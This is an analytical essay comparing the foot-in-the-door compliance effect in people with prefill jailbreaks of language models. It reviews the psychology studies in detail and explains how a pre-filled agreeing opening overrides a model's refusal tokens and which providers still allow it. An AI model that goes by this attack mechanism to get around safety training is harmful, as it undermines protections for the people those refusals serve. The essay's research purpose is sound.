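# Foot-in-the-door compliance and pre-filled openings in language-model jailbreaks

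## The question, and how a model comes to continue text it did not write

In the foot-in-the-door effect, people become more likely to agree to a large request after they have received or granted a smaller one. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported it in 1966. A common explanation draws on self-perception theory, Daryl Bem's view that people infer their attitudes partly by observing their own freely chosen behaviour. On this account, someone who has done a small favour concludes that they are the sort of person who does favours, and so becomes more willing to agree to the larger request.

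Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show an effect that looks similar. If a user writes the first words of a model's reply, and those words accept a harmful request, the model becomes more likely to fulfil it. Researchers call this prefilling, and it is one of many jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safety training.

Whether foot-in-the-door compliance and pre-filled openings work the same way depends largely on authorship. Self-perception theory requires people to see the earlier act as their own, not as something forced on them or supplied by someone else. A pre-filled opening is text that someone else wrote for the model. So either the model treats the opening as its own words anyway, or the effect in models does not depend on self-attribution.

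### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request x and the part of the reply that already exists, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". A simple program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this loop produces a reply of any length, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

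Only the request and the earlier tokens stand to the right of the bar. The formula has no entry for who wrote them. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define prefilling as an override of the first k steps of the loop. The attacker fixes the tokens ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and the model takes over at the next position:

P(y_(k+1) | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

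A language model receives only tokens, with no separate record of who wrote them. In a standard transformer, the design that most current language models share, the computation for a token is the same whether the sampling program drew it or a person pasted it in.

The formula includes no label for who wrote each token, but a model could still infer it. At each position the model predicts the next token, and a pasted token may be one to which it assigned a very low probability. That mismatch is a possible clue to authorship, but it would take experiments to show whether models use it.

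### Role markers and refusal training

A language model receives a chat as one long string, in which hidden labels called role markers show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. In an older interface from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the markers were the words "Human" and "Assistant", and a developer could prefill the reply by typing text after "Assistant". Newer interfaces give each message a role field instead. According to Anthropic's developer reference page *Create a Message*, the company trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and if the last message in a request has the assistant role, the reply continues directly from it. The page's example is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the answer already written up to an opening bracket, so the next token is almost certain to be a letter.

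A role marker is the closest thing in the input to a record of authorship, but it identifies only the turn a passage appears in, not who wrote it. Text that the model generated in the current conversation (on-policy text) therefore carries the same marker as text that somebody inserted into the assistant's turn (off-policy text).

A model learns to produce the assistant's turns in two stages. The first, pretraining, yields a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes the base model as a passive observer. It can't affect the writing it learns to predict, so it has no incentive to recognise its own output. The paper also discusses the view, developed by the pseudonymous writer Janus and the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, that a base model is a simulator, able to run any character latent in its training text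 but with no identity of its own. On that view, the assistant is one of many characters, and the chat format calls it up. The second stage trains the model to act as the assistant, which Asvin G. and Lindsey argue could change the model's relationship to the text it produces. This stage typically trains the model only on the assistant's lines, and may select them for success at tasks or human approval instead of their likelihood as text.

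Refusals come from this second stage. Struppek and colleagues describe safety training as often working by giving high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request. Much of the protection is therefore in the first few steps of the loop, which a prefill overrides.

Suppose a model opens with agreement in one reply out of a thousand, gives a harmful answer nine times in ten after such an opening, and otherwise refuses. Its rate of harmful answers is then 0.09 per cent. If a user pre-fills the same agreement every time, the rate rises to 90 per cent. The model itself has not changed, but every reply now starts with an opening it rarely produces on its own. Conditional probability alone can therefore produce a thousandfold increase, without any commitment or self-image, so the size of a prefilling effect is not by itself evidence for a psychological explanation.

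### Who can prefill

Anyone can prefill a model whose weights (its learned parameters) are public, since whoever runs the model also controls the sampling loop. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models from six providers and got harmful answers from all of them, often with success rates above 95 per cent.

A closed model runs on its owner's servers, so prefilling depends on the programming interface the owner offers developers. People using an ordinary chat window generally can't prefill a reply. Developers can set the earlier messages in a conversation but usually can't start the model's reply, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*.

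Anthropic was long the prominent exception. Its 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended the technique for skipping preambles, enforcing output formats and keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic has since withdrawn it from newer models. *Prompting best practices*, in its November 2026 version, states that the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models reject any request that ends in a partial assistant message, while earlier models still accept one. It explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. The page lists avoiding needless refusals among the former uses of prefills, a legitimate use of the same mechanism that the jailbreak exploits. The set of Claude models that still accept a prefill is shrinking. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) set the retirement of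 Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November and warn that prefills written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on its successor, Haiku 5.5.

Google made a similar change with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released on 21 July. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list new rules on the last turn of a request among the potentially breaking changes. According to EvoLink (2026), a vendor of access to AI models, both models return an error if the last turn belongs to the model, and Google has said that the rule will apply to every model it releases afterwards. The evidence for OpenAI and xAI is second-hand. MemberJunction's *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide*, which documents a software framework that connects to many providers, lists both as not supporting prefills. This applies only to OpenAI's hosted models. The company has also published the weights of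 its GPT-OSS models, which Struppek and colleagues prefilled like any others.

Other providers still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation, as of November 2026, describes a trial setting that forces a reply to begin with text the developer supplies. When the model reasons before answering, the developer can supply the reasoning as well. MemberJunction lists native support at the French developer Mistral, at the hosting company Groq and in Ollama, a program for running models on a user's own computer. Huawei Cloud, which hosts models for customers, documented the option in August 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* described an equivalent in 2025. By late 2026, prefilling is mainly available with open-weight models and through some of the services that sell access to them.

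### Agreeing openings, harmless openings and earlier turns

Discussions of jailbreaks often conflate three things whose differences matter for the comparison with people. An agreeing opening accepts the harmful request but doesn't yet carry it out. A harmless opening is innocuous text that comes before the harmful part of the same reply. A user can prefill this text or ask the model to begin with it. A harmless earlier turn is a question and answer completed before the harmful request.

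| | Where the text stands | Relation to the harmful request | Who supplies the first words of the reply to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opening | At the start of the reply | Accepts it | Whoever prefills |
| Harmless opening | At the start of the reply | Comes before the harmful part, without itself being harmful | Whoever prefills, or the model if the user elicits the text |
| Harmless earlier turn | In a completed exchange | Predates it | The model |

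The last column matters because refusal training makes a refusal likely in the first tokens of an assistant turn. A pre-filled agreeing opening supplies those tokens, so the model doesn't generate them. After a harmless earlier turn, however, the harmful request opens a fresh assistant turn, and the model generates the first tokens itself. If acceptance still rises, skipping those tokens can't be the cause.

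The closest match to the human foot-in-the-door experiments is a conversation in which the model itself grants a small, harmless request and the user then makes a larger one. A pre-filled agreeing opening is more like someone else answering "yes" to the large request on a person's behalf and leaving that person to continue the sentence. A finding about such openings is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about whether models show a foot-in-the-door effect.

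Anthropic's ban covers only the last assistant message, so developers may still place assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation, including messages that no model wrote. The newest Claude models add a partial check. According to Anthropic's release notes, a request fails if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 produced in a later turn. The company presents the check as a defence against distillation, the training of rival systems on a model's output. The check does not block an invented history sent without such reasoning.

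### Three explanations and what they predict

There are three possible explanations for why a model might continue in the direction set by an opening. They predict different results for an experiment that keeps the opening's words fixed and changes only their stated author.

The simplest explanation is that the model merely continues text. A harmful answer is likely to follow an agreement to give one, whoever wrote the agreement, so changing the author should make no difference. This fits both the formula and the picture of the model as a simulator not committed to any one character. It is harder to test than it looks, because any statement about authorship also adds to the text the model conditions on. In ordinary writing, what follows a sentence changes if somebody disowns it, and a model that only continues text would have learned that too. A fair test therefore needs a control, such as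 a remark of similar length and tone that doesn't mention authorship.

Another possibility is that the model stays consistent with itself. This explanation, the counterpart of self-perception theory, predicts that the effect shrinks once the model has been told that it did not write the opening. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a base model was about equally uncertain when reading its own text and other models' text, whereas the assistant-trained version was markedly less uncertain when reading its own. If consistency depends on a difference like this, it should be weak or absent in base models. Testing this would require something other than harmful requests, since a base model has had no refusal training for an opening to overcome.

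Or the model may treat the opening as evidence about its situation. An assistant is more likely to agree to a dangerous request in some settings, such as fiction or a conversation with someone who has special permission, so the opening shifts the model's estimate of which setting it is in. If so, the opening's effect depends on both its content and its source. An agreement is stronger evidence about what is permissible than a harmless remark is. The same agreement should count for more if it comes from the company that deployed the model than if it comes from an unknown intruder, whose presence is a reason for suspicion and might even make the model less likely to comply than it would be with no opening.

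A weaker effect under the label "someone else wrote this" would count against plain continuation but would not decide between the consistency and evidence accounts. Comparing two authors other than the model, one trustworthy and one not, would help, because only the evidence account gives a reason for the effect to differ between them. Using another model's reply instead would not work as a substitute, because it changes the words as well as the author.

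The stated author must also be distinguished from the role marker. When a reply breaks off midway, Anthropic now advises developers to quote the unfinished text in the user's message and describe it as the model's own previous response. This changes the role marker but not the words or the stated author. If an experiment moves an opening into the user's turn and also says the model didn't write it, either change could cause a drop in compliance.

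## Freedman and Fraser's experiments and how well they have held up

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) describes two field experiments in Palo Alto, California. Both ended with a large request that most people turn down, and the researchers varied what happened a few days or weeks before it. They counted anyone who agreed to the large request as complying.

### The soap survey and the home visit

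For the first experiment, the researchers picked housewives at random from the telephone directory. A caller said he worked for the California Consumers' Group and asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

The caller had also phoned three groups of the women three days earlier. He asked the first group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. He made the same request of the second group, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would contact them if needed. He described the organisation and its survey to the third group without asking for anything. A control group received no earlier call.

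With 36 women in each group, agreement to the home visit was:

- 52.8 per cent (19 women) after the soap survey
- 33.3 per cent (12 women) after a request to take the survey, with no questions asked
- 27.8 per cent (10 women) after a call with no request
- 22.2 per cent (8 women) with no earlier call

The call with no request controlled for familiarity. People may let strangers in more readily if they have heard of the organisation, as the women who had answered questions about soap had. But only two more women agreed after the call with no request than after no earlier call, so familiarity can't explain much of the rise to 19.

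The result for the group that agreed without acting is ambiguous. Twelve of these women accepted, four more than in the control group and seven fewer than after the full survey, but with groups this small neither difference is statistically significant. The result fits either a modest effect of agreeing alone or no effect until the person does something. The women in this group may also have thought they still owed the caller a survey, which would put them in a different position from people who had simply said yes.

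Only about two thirds of the women who heard the first request agreed to answer questions about soap, and none of those who refused later accepted the home visit. *The safe-driving sign study*, a psychology blog post from the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning that examines the 1966 paper closely, points out that Freedman and Fraser still included the refusers in their percentages.

Freedman and Fraser were right to include people who refused the first request in their results. People who grant a small request are probably more obliging than average, so comparing only them with an unselected control group would produce a difference even if the first request had no effect. The published percentages avoid this problem, but they understate the effect on the people who agreed.

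A rough correction can account for the women who refused the first request. About 24 of the 36 women in the survey group granted it, and all 19 who agreed to the home visit were among them, or about 79 per cent of the 24. If a third of the control group would also have refused the soap questions, and these women would have refused the home visit too, then the eight control women who agreed came from a group of about 24, or 33 per cent. On these assumptions, the first request raised agreement by about 46 percentage points among the women willing to grant it, compared with 31 points in the group as a whole.

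The assumption about refusers could be wrong. If people infer what they are like from what they do, a woman who turned down the soap survey might have concluded that she was someone who says no to such calls, and become less likely to accept the visit than if nobody had phoned. None of the refusers later accepted the visit, which fits this idea but also fits the simpler one that they were hard to persuade from the start.

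Another weakness is that the person making the first call knew which group each woman was in. This was hard to avoid, since he had to say different things to each group. But a caller who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally be a little warmer or more patient with some people than with others.

### The lawn sign

In the second experiment, different people made the two requests, and those who made the large one did not know what residents had been asked before. They asked residents to accept a safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign was badly lettered and so big that it would have hidden most of the front of the house.

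Two weeks earlier, other researchers had visited four of the five groups with a small request. They asked people either to sign a petition or to put a three-inch-square sign in a window, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Depending on the group, the first request matched the second in issue, task, both or neither.

| First request | Match with the large request | Agreed to the large sign |
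|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | Issue and task | 76.0% (19 of 25) |
| Safe-driving petition | Issue only | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | Task only | 47.6% (10 of 21) |
| Petition to keep California beautiful | Neither | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
| None | No first request | 16.7% (4 of 24) |

The surprising result is in the bottom two rows. A petition about scenery has little to do with a road-safety billboard, and a different person had brought it two weeks earlier, yet agreement was almost three times as high as in the control group. A bond with the person asking, or a debt to that person, does not easily explain this result. Matching the issue alone or the task alone added nothing to the effect of the unrelated petition. Only the group that matched on both did better. Each group had about 20 people, so one household changes a percentage by four or five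 points.

Treating the experiment's 112 residents as independent cases also makes the results look more precise than they are. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of houses to conditions and approached every third or fourth home along them. A modern analyst would want to correct for this, because neighbours tend to resemble each other in income and outlook, and may talk to each other about a visitor with a petition.

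It's also unclear how many people granted the small request. Freedman and Fraser reported that the rates were similar across the four groups, but didn't say what they were. Macmillan Learning found no basis in the paper for the claim, common in later accounts, that nearly everyone agreed. As in the first experiment, the percentages include everyone approached, so the lawn-sign experiment strictly measured the effect of receiving a small request, and the effect of granting one has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, since it's hard to see why people who had refused a petition would agree to a billboard.

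Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who agrees may become, in his own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort ...". This would explain why signing a petition about scenery could make people more willing to help a campaign about driving. But they stated that their data could neither support nor refute the idea. They had recorded what people agreed to but had not measured how people saw themselves. The best-known explanation of the effect began as a conjecture, which Bem's theory later developed and other researchers set out to test.

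### How large the effect is on average

Freedman and Fraser studied hundreds of people in one Californian town, which is a narrow base for a general claim about human behaviour, and psychologists soon tried other requests. Patricia Pliner and colleagues reported in 1974 that residents who had agreed to wear a cancer charity's sticker gave more generously the next day. In 1978 Peter Reingen got the effect within a single conversation by asking students a few survey questions about a heart-disease charity before asking them to donate to it. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig found in 1991 that people answered intrusive questions on the telephone more readily if milder personal questions came first.

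These successes give too favourable a picture. A meta-analysis, which pools many experiments into one estimate, also includes the failures. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, estimated the effect at r = .17 even under the best conditions. Here r is the correlation between receiving the first request and agreeing to the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

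The 1966 results were much stronger. On the same scale, the effect was r = .32 for the soap survey compared with no earlier call, and r = .59 for the small safe-driving sign compared with no earlier request. Without an earlier call, 22.2 per cent of women accepted the home visit. An r of .17 would raise that to about 38 per cent, but Freedman and Fraser got 52.8 per cent.

Small experiments can easily miss an effect of this size. A researcher needs about 130 people in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 22 to 38 per cent. With 36, as in the soap experiment, the chance is about three in ten, so a single failure to find the effect is weak evidence against it. Small groups are also a reason to doubt the striking early successes, because the results that reach significance in such groups tend to be the ones that chance has exaggerated. They also help explain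 why the 1966 comparison between agreeing and acting settled so little. The difference between the women who only agreed and the control group was equivalent to r = .12, not far below the later estimate for the technique as a whole.

The meta-analyses also examined what makes the technique work better or worse. Dillard and colleagues found that it works only with prosocial requests, meaning those that benefit others or a good cause. The time between the two requests made no difference, which fits the original experiments, where the gaps were three days and two weeks. Offering an incentive with the first request did matter, and a payment gives people a reason for having agreed other than their own character. A 1986 review by Edward Fern and colleagues found that the effect appears whether one person makes both requests or two people make one each.

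The evidence on how much a person must do in response to the first request is less consistent. Self-perception theory predicts that people who do more at first will be more likely to agree later. Dillard explained in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990) that "doing more" can mean either receiving a larger first request or carrying the request out rather than only agreeing to it. The 1984 meta-analysis found no relation between either of these and later agreement, and concluded that the theory was seriously flawed. However, even a failed attempt to help can be enough to increase agreement. In an experiment Dariusz Dolinski published in 2000, passers-by were asked for directions to a street that did not exist. They could not help, but 58 per cent of them then agreed to watch a stranger's heavy bag, compared with 34 per cent of people who had not been asked for directions.

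Seligman, Miller and colleagues (1976) predicted in *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* that a small request would increase compliance with a large one only if both concerned the same issue. In his 1999 review of the field, Jerry Burger recorded no difference between same-issue and different-issue requests in their experiment. This agrees with the lawn-sign result, in which a small request that shared only its issue with the large one worked no better than one that shared nothing with it.

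Burger's review describes the procedure as triggering several psychological processes at once, some of which raise agreement and some of which lower it. For example, a person may want to be consistent but may also resent being asked again. If that is right, the small average effect combines situations where the technique works well with others where it backfires.

### Repeating the soap experiment in 2003 and 2013

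In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski reported a direct replication of the household-products experiment, repeating the original procedure as closely as possible in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance had also fallen over the decade. They noted that nobody had obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's in the half-century since the original experiment.

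Only one of four replication attempts succeeded, a weak result for a textbook finding, but it is unclear why the others failed. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attributed the results to the procedure's high ecological validity, or closeness to everyday life. A stranger's phone call asking to send men into the house meant something different in 2013 than in 1966. If nearly everyone refuses such a request regardless of what preceded it, a first request is unlikely to show an effect. Macmillan Learning makes a similar point and suggests that conceptual replications, which test the same idea with requests suited to their own time, may be more informative.

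Evidence from a related technique supports this reading. In the door-in-the-face technique, the first request is so large that the person refuses it, and a smaller one follows. Its average effect in the 1984 meta-analysis was r = .15, about the same as for foot-in-the-door. Yet Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the 1975 experiment that made the technique famous and found agreement rates close to the original ones (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*). Techniques of this kind don't necessarily stop working with age, so the home visit itself is a plausible cause of the results in Poland and Ukraine. However, the comparison is indirect and can't show that a better-chosen request would have restored the foot-in-the-door effect there.

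More recent writers still treat the effect as real but conditional. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022), a paper on support for blood donation, says the effect depends partly on people feeling free to refuse and having no reason for the first act other than goodwill. It also notes that studies, including those on blood donation, have not consistently found that a small first act leads to further action.

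Overall, the evidence supports a small average effect that depends heavily on the request and the setting. The 1966 percentages are useful for comparing the conditions but a poor guide to how much a first request usually changes people's behaviour.

### Matching the human conditions to model openings

The conditions in Freedman and Fraser's 1966 experiments roughly correspond to different ways of starting a model's reply. One condition corresponds to an opening that accepts the request and already contains some of the harmful content.

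| Human condition | Agreed to the large request (control group) | Nearest model opening | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the small request without acting | 33.3% (22.2%) | Agreeing opening | The women had agreed only to the small request; the opening accepts the harmful one |
| Agreeing and acting | 52.8% (22.2%) | Opening that already contains harmful content | The survey was a separate, completed task; the content is the first part of the harmful answer |
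| Receiving a first request with a different issue and task | 47.4% (16.7%) | Harmless opening | Residents could refuse the petition; a model cannot refuse a pre-filled opening |

The call with no request also has a counterpart in pre-filled text that neither agrees to a request nor helps with one. Testing such text would show how much of an effect comes from having any words at the start of the reply.

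Freedman and Fraser's first experiment differs most from prefilling in how it handles refusal. A third of the women refused the soap survey but were still counted in the results. A model cannot refuse a prefill, so every attempt includes the opening. The closest human comparison to a prefilling result is therefore the estimated rise in compliance with the second request among women willing to grant the first, from about 33 to 79 per cent. If a user instead asks the model to write a harmless opening itself, the model can refuse, and those refusals should be counted, as they were in 1966. Dropping them would select the conversations in which the model was already inclined to comply.

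The outcomes also differ. Freedman and Fraser counted spoken agreement, whereas an attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce harmful answers. People don't always do what they agree to do. For door-in-the-face, *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) found an average effect of r = .14 on what people said they would do and .08 on what they did. By Freedman and Fraser's measure, a model given an agreeing opening has complied before it generates any tokens, so researchers can learn about the model only from what it writes afterwards.

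A further problem with the third row is that a harmless opening and a harmful continuation don't both support a good cause. The petition to protect scenery and the sign about road safety did, so a person who had signed the first could easily see the second as more of the same, even though their subjects were unrelated. If Dillard and colleagues were right that the human effect needs a prosocial topic, people asked to do something harmful might show no foot-in-the-door effect. A rise in harmful answers after a harmless opening would then have no established human counterpart.

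The effects also differ greatly in size. The foot-in-the-door technique typically raises human compliance by about 16 percentage points, while Struppek and colleagues often had near-total success with prefills. This difference is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because Freedman and Fraser's participants, unlike a prefilled model, could refuse the large request from the first word.

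## Whether people must see the first act as their own

Bem's self-perception theory assumes that people can't fully know their own attitudes by introspection, and that they infer some of them as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances.

Applied to the foot-in-the-door effect, the theory describes four steps:

1. Someone grants a small request that she felt free to refuse.
2. She finds no outside reason for having granted it, such as money or pressure.
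3. She concludes that she is the kind of person who helps in this way.
4. When the larger request comes, she still holds that view of herself, and agreeing fits it.

Dolinski (2009) points out in *People in a freezer* that a belief about oneself can affect a decision only if it is active when the person decides, which in many experiments is days after the first act.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes the third step more exact. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she is or isn't a helpful person, and then signs a petition:

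odds(helpful | signed) = odds(helpful) × P(signed | helpful) / P(signed | not helpful)

If 90 per cent of helpful people and 45 per cent of unhelpful people would sign, the fraction is 2, and her belief that she is helpful should rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Suppose instead that signing earns money, so that 95 per cent of helpful people and 90 per cent of unhelpful people would sign. The fraction is then 1.06, and her belief should rise only to about 51 per cent.

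Pressure, like payment, should weaken the effect because it makes unhelpful people sign too. A first request that almost everyone grants, such as telling a stranger the time, should also weaken it. Using the figures for the unpaid petition, a refusal should lower the woman's belief that she is helpful from 50 to about 15 per cent, but refusing something that hardly anyone would do should barely change it.

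### Payment, pressure and praise

In a 1975 telephone study, Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested how refusing one request affects the response to a later one. They asked some people to answer a few survey questions, which most agreed to do, and asked others to answer a much longer list, which most refused. In a later call asking for a medium-length survey, people who had received the short request were more likely to agree than a control group, while those who had received the long request were less likely to.

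In the door-in-the-face technique, people become more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. Macmillan's textbook chapter *7.5 Compliance* reports that in the original 1975 experiment, only 17 per cent of students agreed to chaperone a trip to the zoo when asked directly. Half agreed if they had just turned down a request to volunteer every week for two years. The chapter attributes the rise to reciprocity, because the smaller request looks like a concession and people feel they should make one in return. The result shows that a first request can change compliance without changing anyone's self-image. It doesn't refute self-perception theory, since almost anyone would refuse a two-year commitment and the refusal is weak evidence about the person.

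In a 1979 review, William DeJong found the research up to then broadly consistent with self-perception theory. Dolinski describes two further results that fit the theory. Zuckerman and colleagues found in 1979 that paying people for the first act weakened the technique. DeJong and Musilli found in 1982 that it also worked less well when a disabled person made the first request, presumably because people felt anyone would have helped.

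In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) measured how participants saw themselves. Each student came to fill in questionnaires alongside an accomplice of the researchers who posed as another participant. While the experimenter was out of the room, the accomplice asked the student to support a petition about homelessness. The student then filled in the questionnaires, which included a scale of altruism. Two days later, someone else asked the student to help with a food drive.

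In the control group, which received no petition, 32 per cent volunteered, compared with 51 per cent of those who had signed without payment or praise. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is equivalent to about r = .19, close to the .17 that Dillard and colleagues estimated for the technique in 1984.

Students paid a dollar to sign rated themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did, and were no more willing than the control group to help with the food drive. Payment therefore removed the effect but didn't reverse it, as the theory predicts if people learn nothing about themselves from a paid act. Students the accomplice called helpful rated themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often than students who weren't called helpful.

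Burger and Caldwell also ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a change in one measure accounts for a treatment's effect on another. It supported the view that changes in self-concept explained the changes in volunteering. This is the best direct evidence for the theory, but such an analysis can't exclude a third factor that affected both measures. For example, praise may have put students in a good mood, which made them rate themselves more kindly and feel more like helping.

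Self-perception is also not the only theory that could explain the payment results. Bem originally proposed it as an alternative explanation for findings on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. Sivacek recounts in a dissertation that people in those experiments changed their attitudes more when they received less for what they did. The dissertation criticises Bem's theory as inconsistent and contradicted by much of the evidence. But dissonance doesn't fit most foot-in-the-door experiments well, because signing a petition for a good cause seldom conflicts with what the signer believes.

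### Measuring the change in self-image

In *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, Gorassini and Olson (1995) ran two experiments that tested the third and fourth steps separately. Participants rated themselves as more helpful if granting the small favour had brought them social approval, and as less helpful if they learned that everyone else was granting it too. But these ratings did not predict who agreed to the large request.

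The third step of the theory therefore held in these experiments, but the fourth did not. People drew the expected conclusions about themselves, and inferred less from an act that anyone would perform, but these conclusions didn't affect what they did next. Before the experiments began, women saw themselves as more helpful than men did, and this difference did predict agreement to the large request. A long-held self-image may influence such decisions even if one formed from a single small favour doesn't.

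The size of the first act is another difficulty for the self-perception account. Dillard's field experiment in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* found, as the 1984 meta-analysis had, that neither making the first request larger nor having people carry it out raises later compliance. It also found no effect on attitudes. Dillard concluded that a strict self-perception account fails, but that a looser one, in which people draw some conclusion about themselves, remains possible. Dolinski's experiment with the non-existent street is also hard to explain on the strict account, because trying to give directions is ordinary courtesy and should reveal little about a person.

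By 2009, Dolinski knew of only one experiment, by Burger and Caldwell, that had detected the change in self-image and linked it to later compliance. He doubted that the result reflected everyday behaviour. Burger and Caldwell had measured altruism immediately after the first act, while studies that measured self-image later, such as the next day, had found no change. The change might fade quickly, or the questionnaire might create it by making people think about how altruistic they are.

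His main objection is that the theory ignores what happens to people between the two requests. To find out how many other requests people receive, he asked 12 students to keep diaries for four days and another 12 to send a text message whenever someone asked them for something. The diary group recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76 per cent. The text-message group recorded 11.8 and granted 62 per cent.

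The average gap between requests in foot-in-the-door studies is 4.4 days. At these rates, a participant would receive about 40 to 50 other requests in that time and refuse 10 to 20 of them. The control group would also have granted about 30 requests each before the experimenter contacted them. If granting any request changed people's self-image, it's hard to see why granting the experimenter's would stand out.

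A defender of the theory could reply that many of these requests were for the time or for directions, which nearly everyone grants, so granting them reveals little. This only partly answers the objection, because nine of the twelve diary-keepers had to decide at least once whether to fill in a questionnaire or survey, a request used in many foot-in-the-door experiments. The objection also applies to other explanations. Freedman and Fraser's effect lasted two weeks, so whatever caused it had to persist through many intervening requests. Perhaps the second request reminds people of the first, and they draw a conclusion from it only then.

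### Other reasons for agreeing again

People may like to be consistent, or to appear so. Earlier studies had found a larger foot-in-the-door effect among people with a strong preference for consistency, according to *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001). Too short a delay between the requests, however, can produce resistance. Consistency with oneself may also matter more in some cultures than in others. Macmillan's chapter describes a 1999 experiment in which American students gave more weight to whether they had granted similar requests before, and Polish students to how many of their peers had. This might help explain why the soap experiment failed in Poland in 2003, but the technique succeeded in Ukraine that year, so the comparison with Americans isn't enough to explain the result.

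Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the usual effect among people with a clear idea of who they are, and a reversal among people without one. This fits a preference for consistency better than a simple reading of Bem, because people need a definite view of themselves before they can act in line with it. On the simple reading of Bem, people who are unsure about themselves should show the stronger effect, since they have the most to learn from their own behaviour.

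Involvement with the issue is a weaker explanation. Signing a petition could make people think and care more about its subject, but this can't explain why signing a petition about scenery made people more likely to agree to a road-safety sign.

Obligation to the person asking can't explain that result either, but it seems important in low-balling, in which people agree to a request before learning of a drawback. In a 1978 experiment that the Macmillan chapter describes, 24 per cent of students agreed to take part in a study when told at once that it began at 7 a.m. When the researchers asked for agreement first and gave the time afterwards, 56 per cent agreed, and 95 per cent of those turned up. The effect tends to disappear if a different person reveals the drawback.

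In one respect, low-balling is closer than foot-in-the-door to a pre-filled agreeing opening, because the early "yes" applies to the request that matters. If low-balling is the nearest human counterpart, then that counterpart depends more on a commitment to another person than on a changed self-image. However, the students had made the commitment themselves, whereas someone else writes the pre-filled opening for the model.

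Agreeing to a first request may also take away a person's excuse for refusing the next one. Someone who has answered one stranger's questions can no longer easily say that she never does surveys. Payment restores the excuse because she can tell herself that she only did it for the money. This explanation therefore predicts Burger and Caldwell's payment result. It doesn't require any lasting change in how helpful people think they are, so it also fits Gorassini and Olson's failure to find a link between self-ratings and compliance.

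Most of these rival explanations still require the first act to be the person's own. If somebody else signs a petition in my name, I have made no promise, lost no excuse and done nothing to be consistent with. Involvement is the exception, because people can also become interested in a subject by reading someone else's views. Evidence against a change in self-image therefore does not necessarily count against the idea that people must see the first act as their own.

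If several of these processes operate at once, as Burger's 1999 review proposed, they can mask one another's effects. Suppose that seeing oneself as helpful raises agreement by 15 percentage points, while annoyance at being asked again lowers it by 10. An experiment would find a rise of only 5 points, which a small study would probably fail to detect. Telling people that everyone else did the favour may also have opposite effects. It gives them less reason to think themselves unusually helpful, but it also gives them a social norm to follow.

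That could hide the effect of self-image in comparisons between groups. It doesn't fully explain why Gorassini and Olson found no link with individual self-ratings, because people in the same group received the same information about what others did. A multiple-process account is also hard to refute if researchers identify the competing processes only after seeing the result. Its value depends on predicting in advance which process will dominate, as the payment studies did.

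### When the answer came from someone else

Choice blindness experiments are closer to prefilling than any of these studies. Researchers present people with a choice or answer that they did not give, tell them it is their own, and see how they respond. Johansson, Hall and colleagues named the effect in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many participants failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

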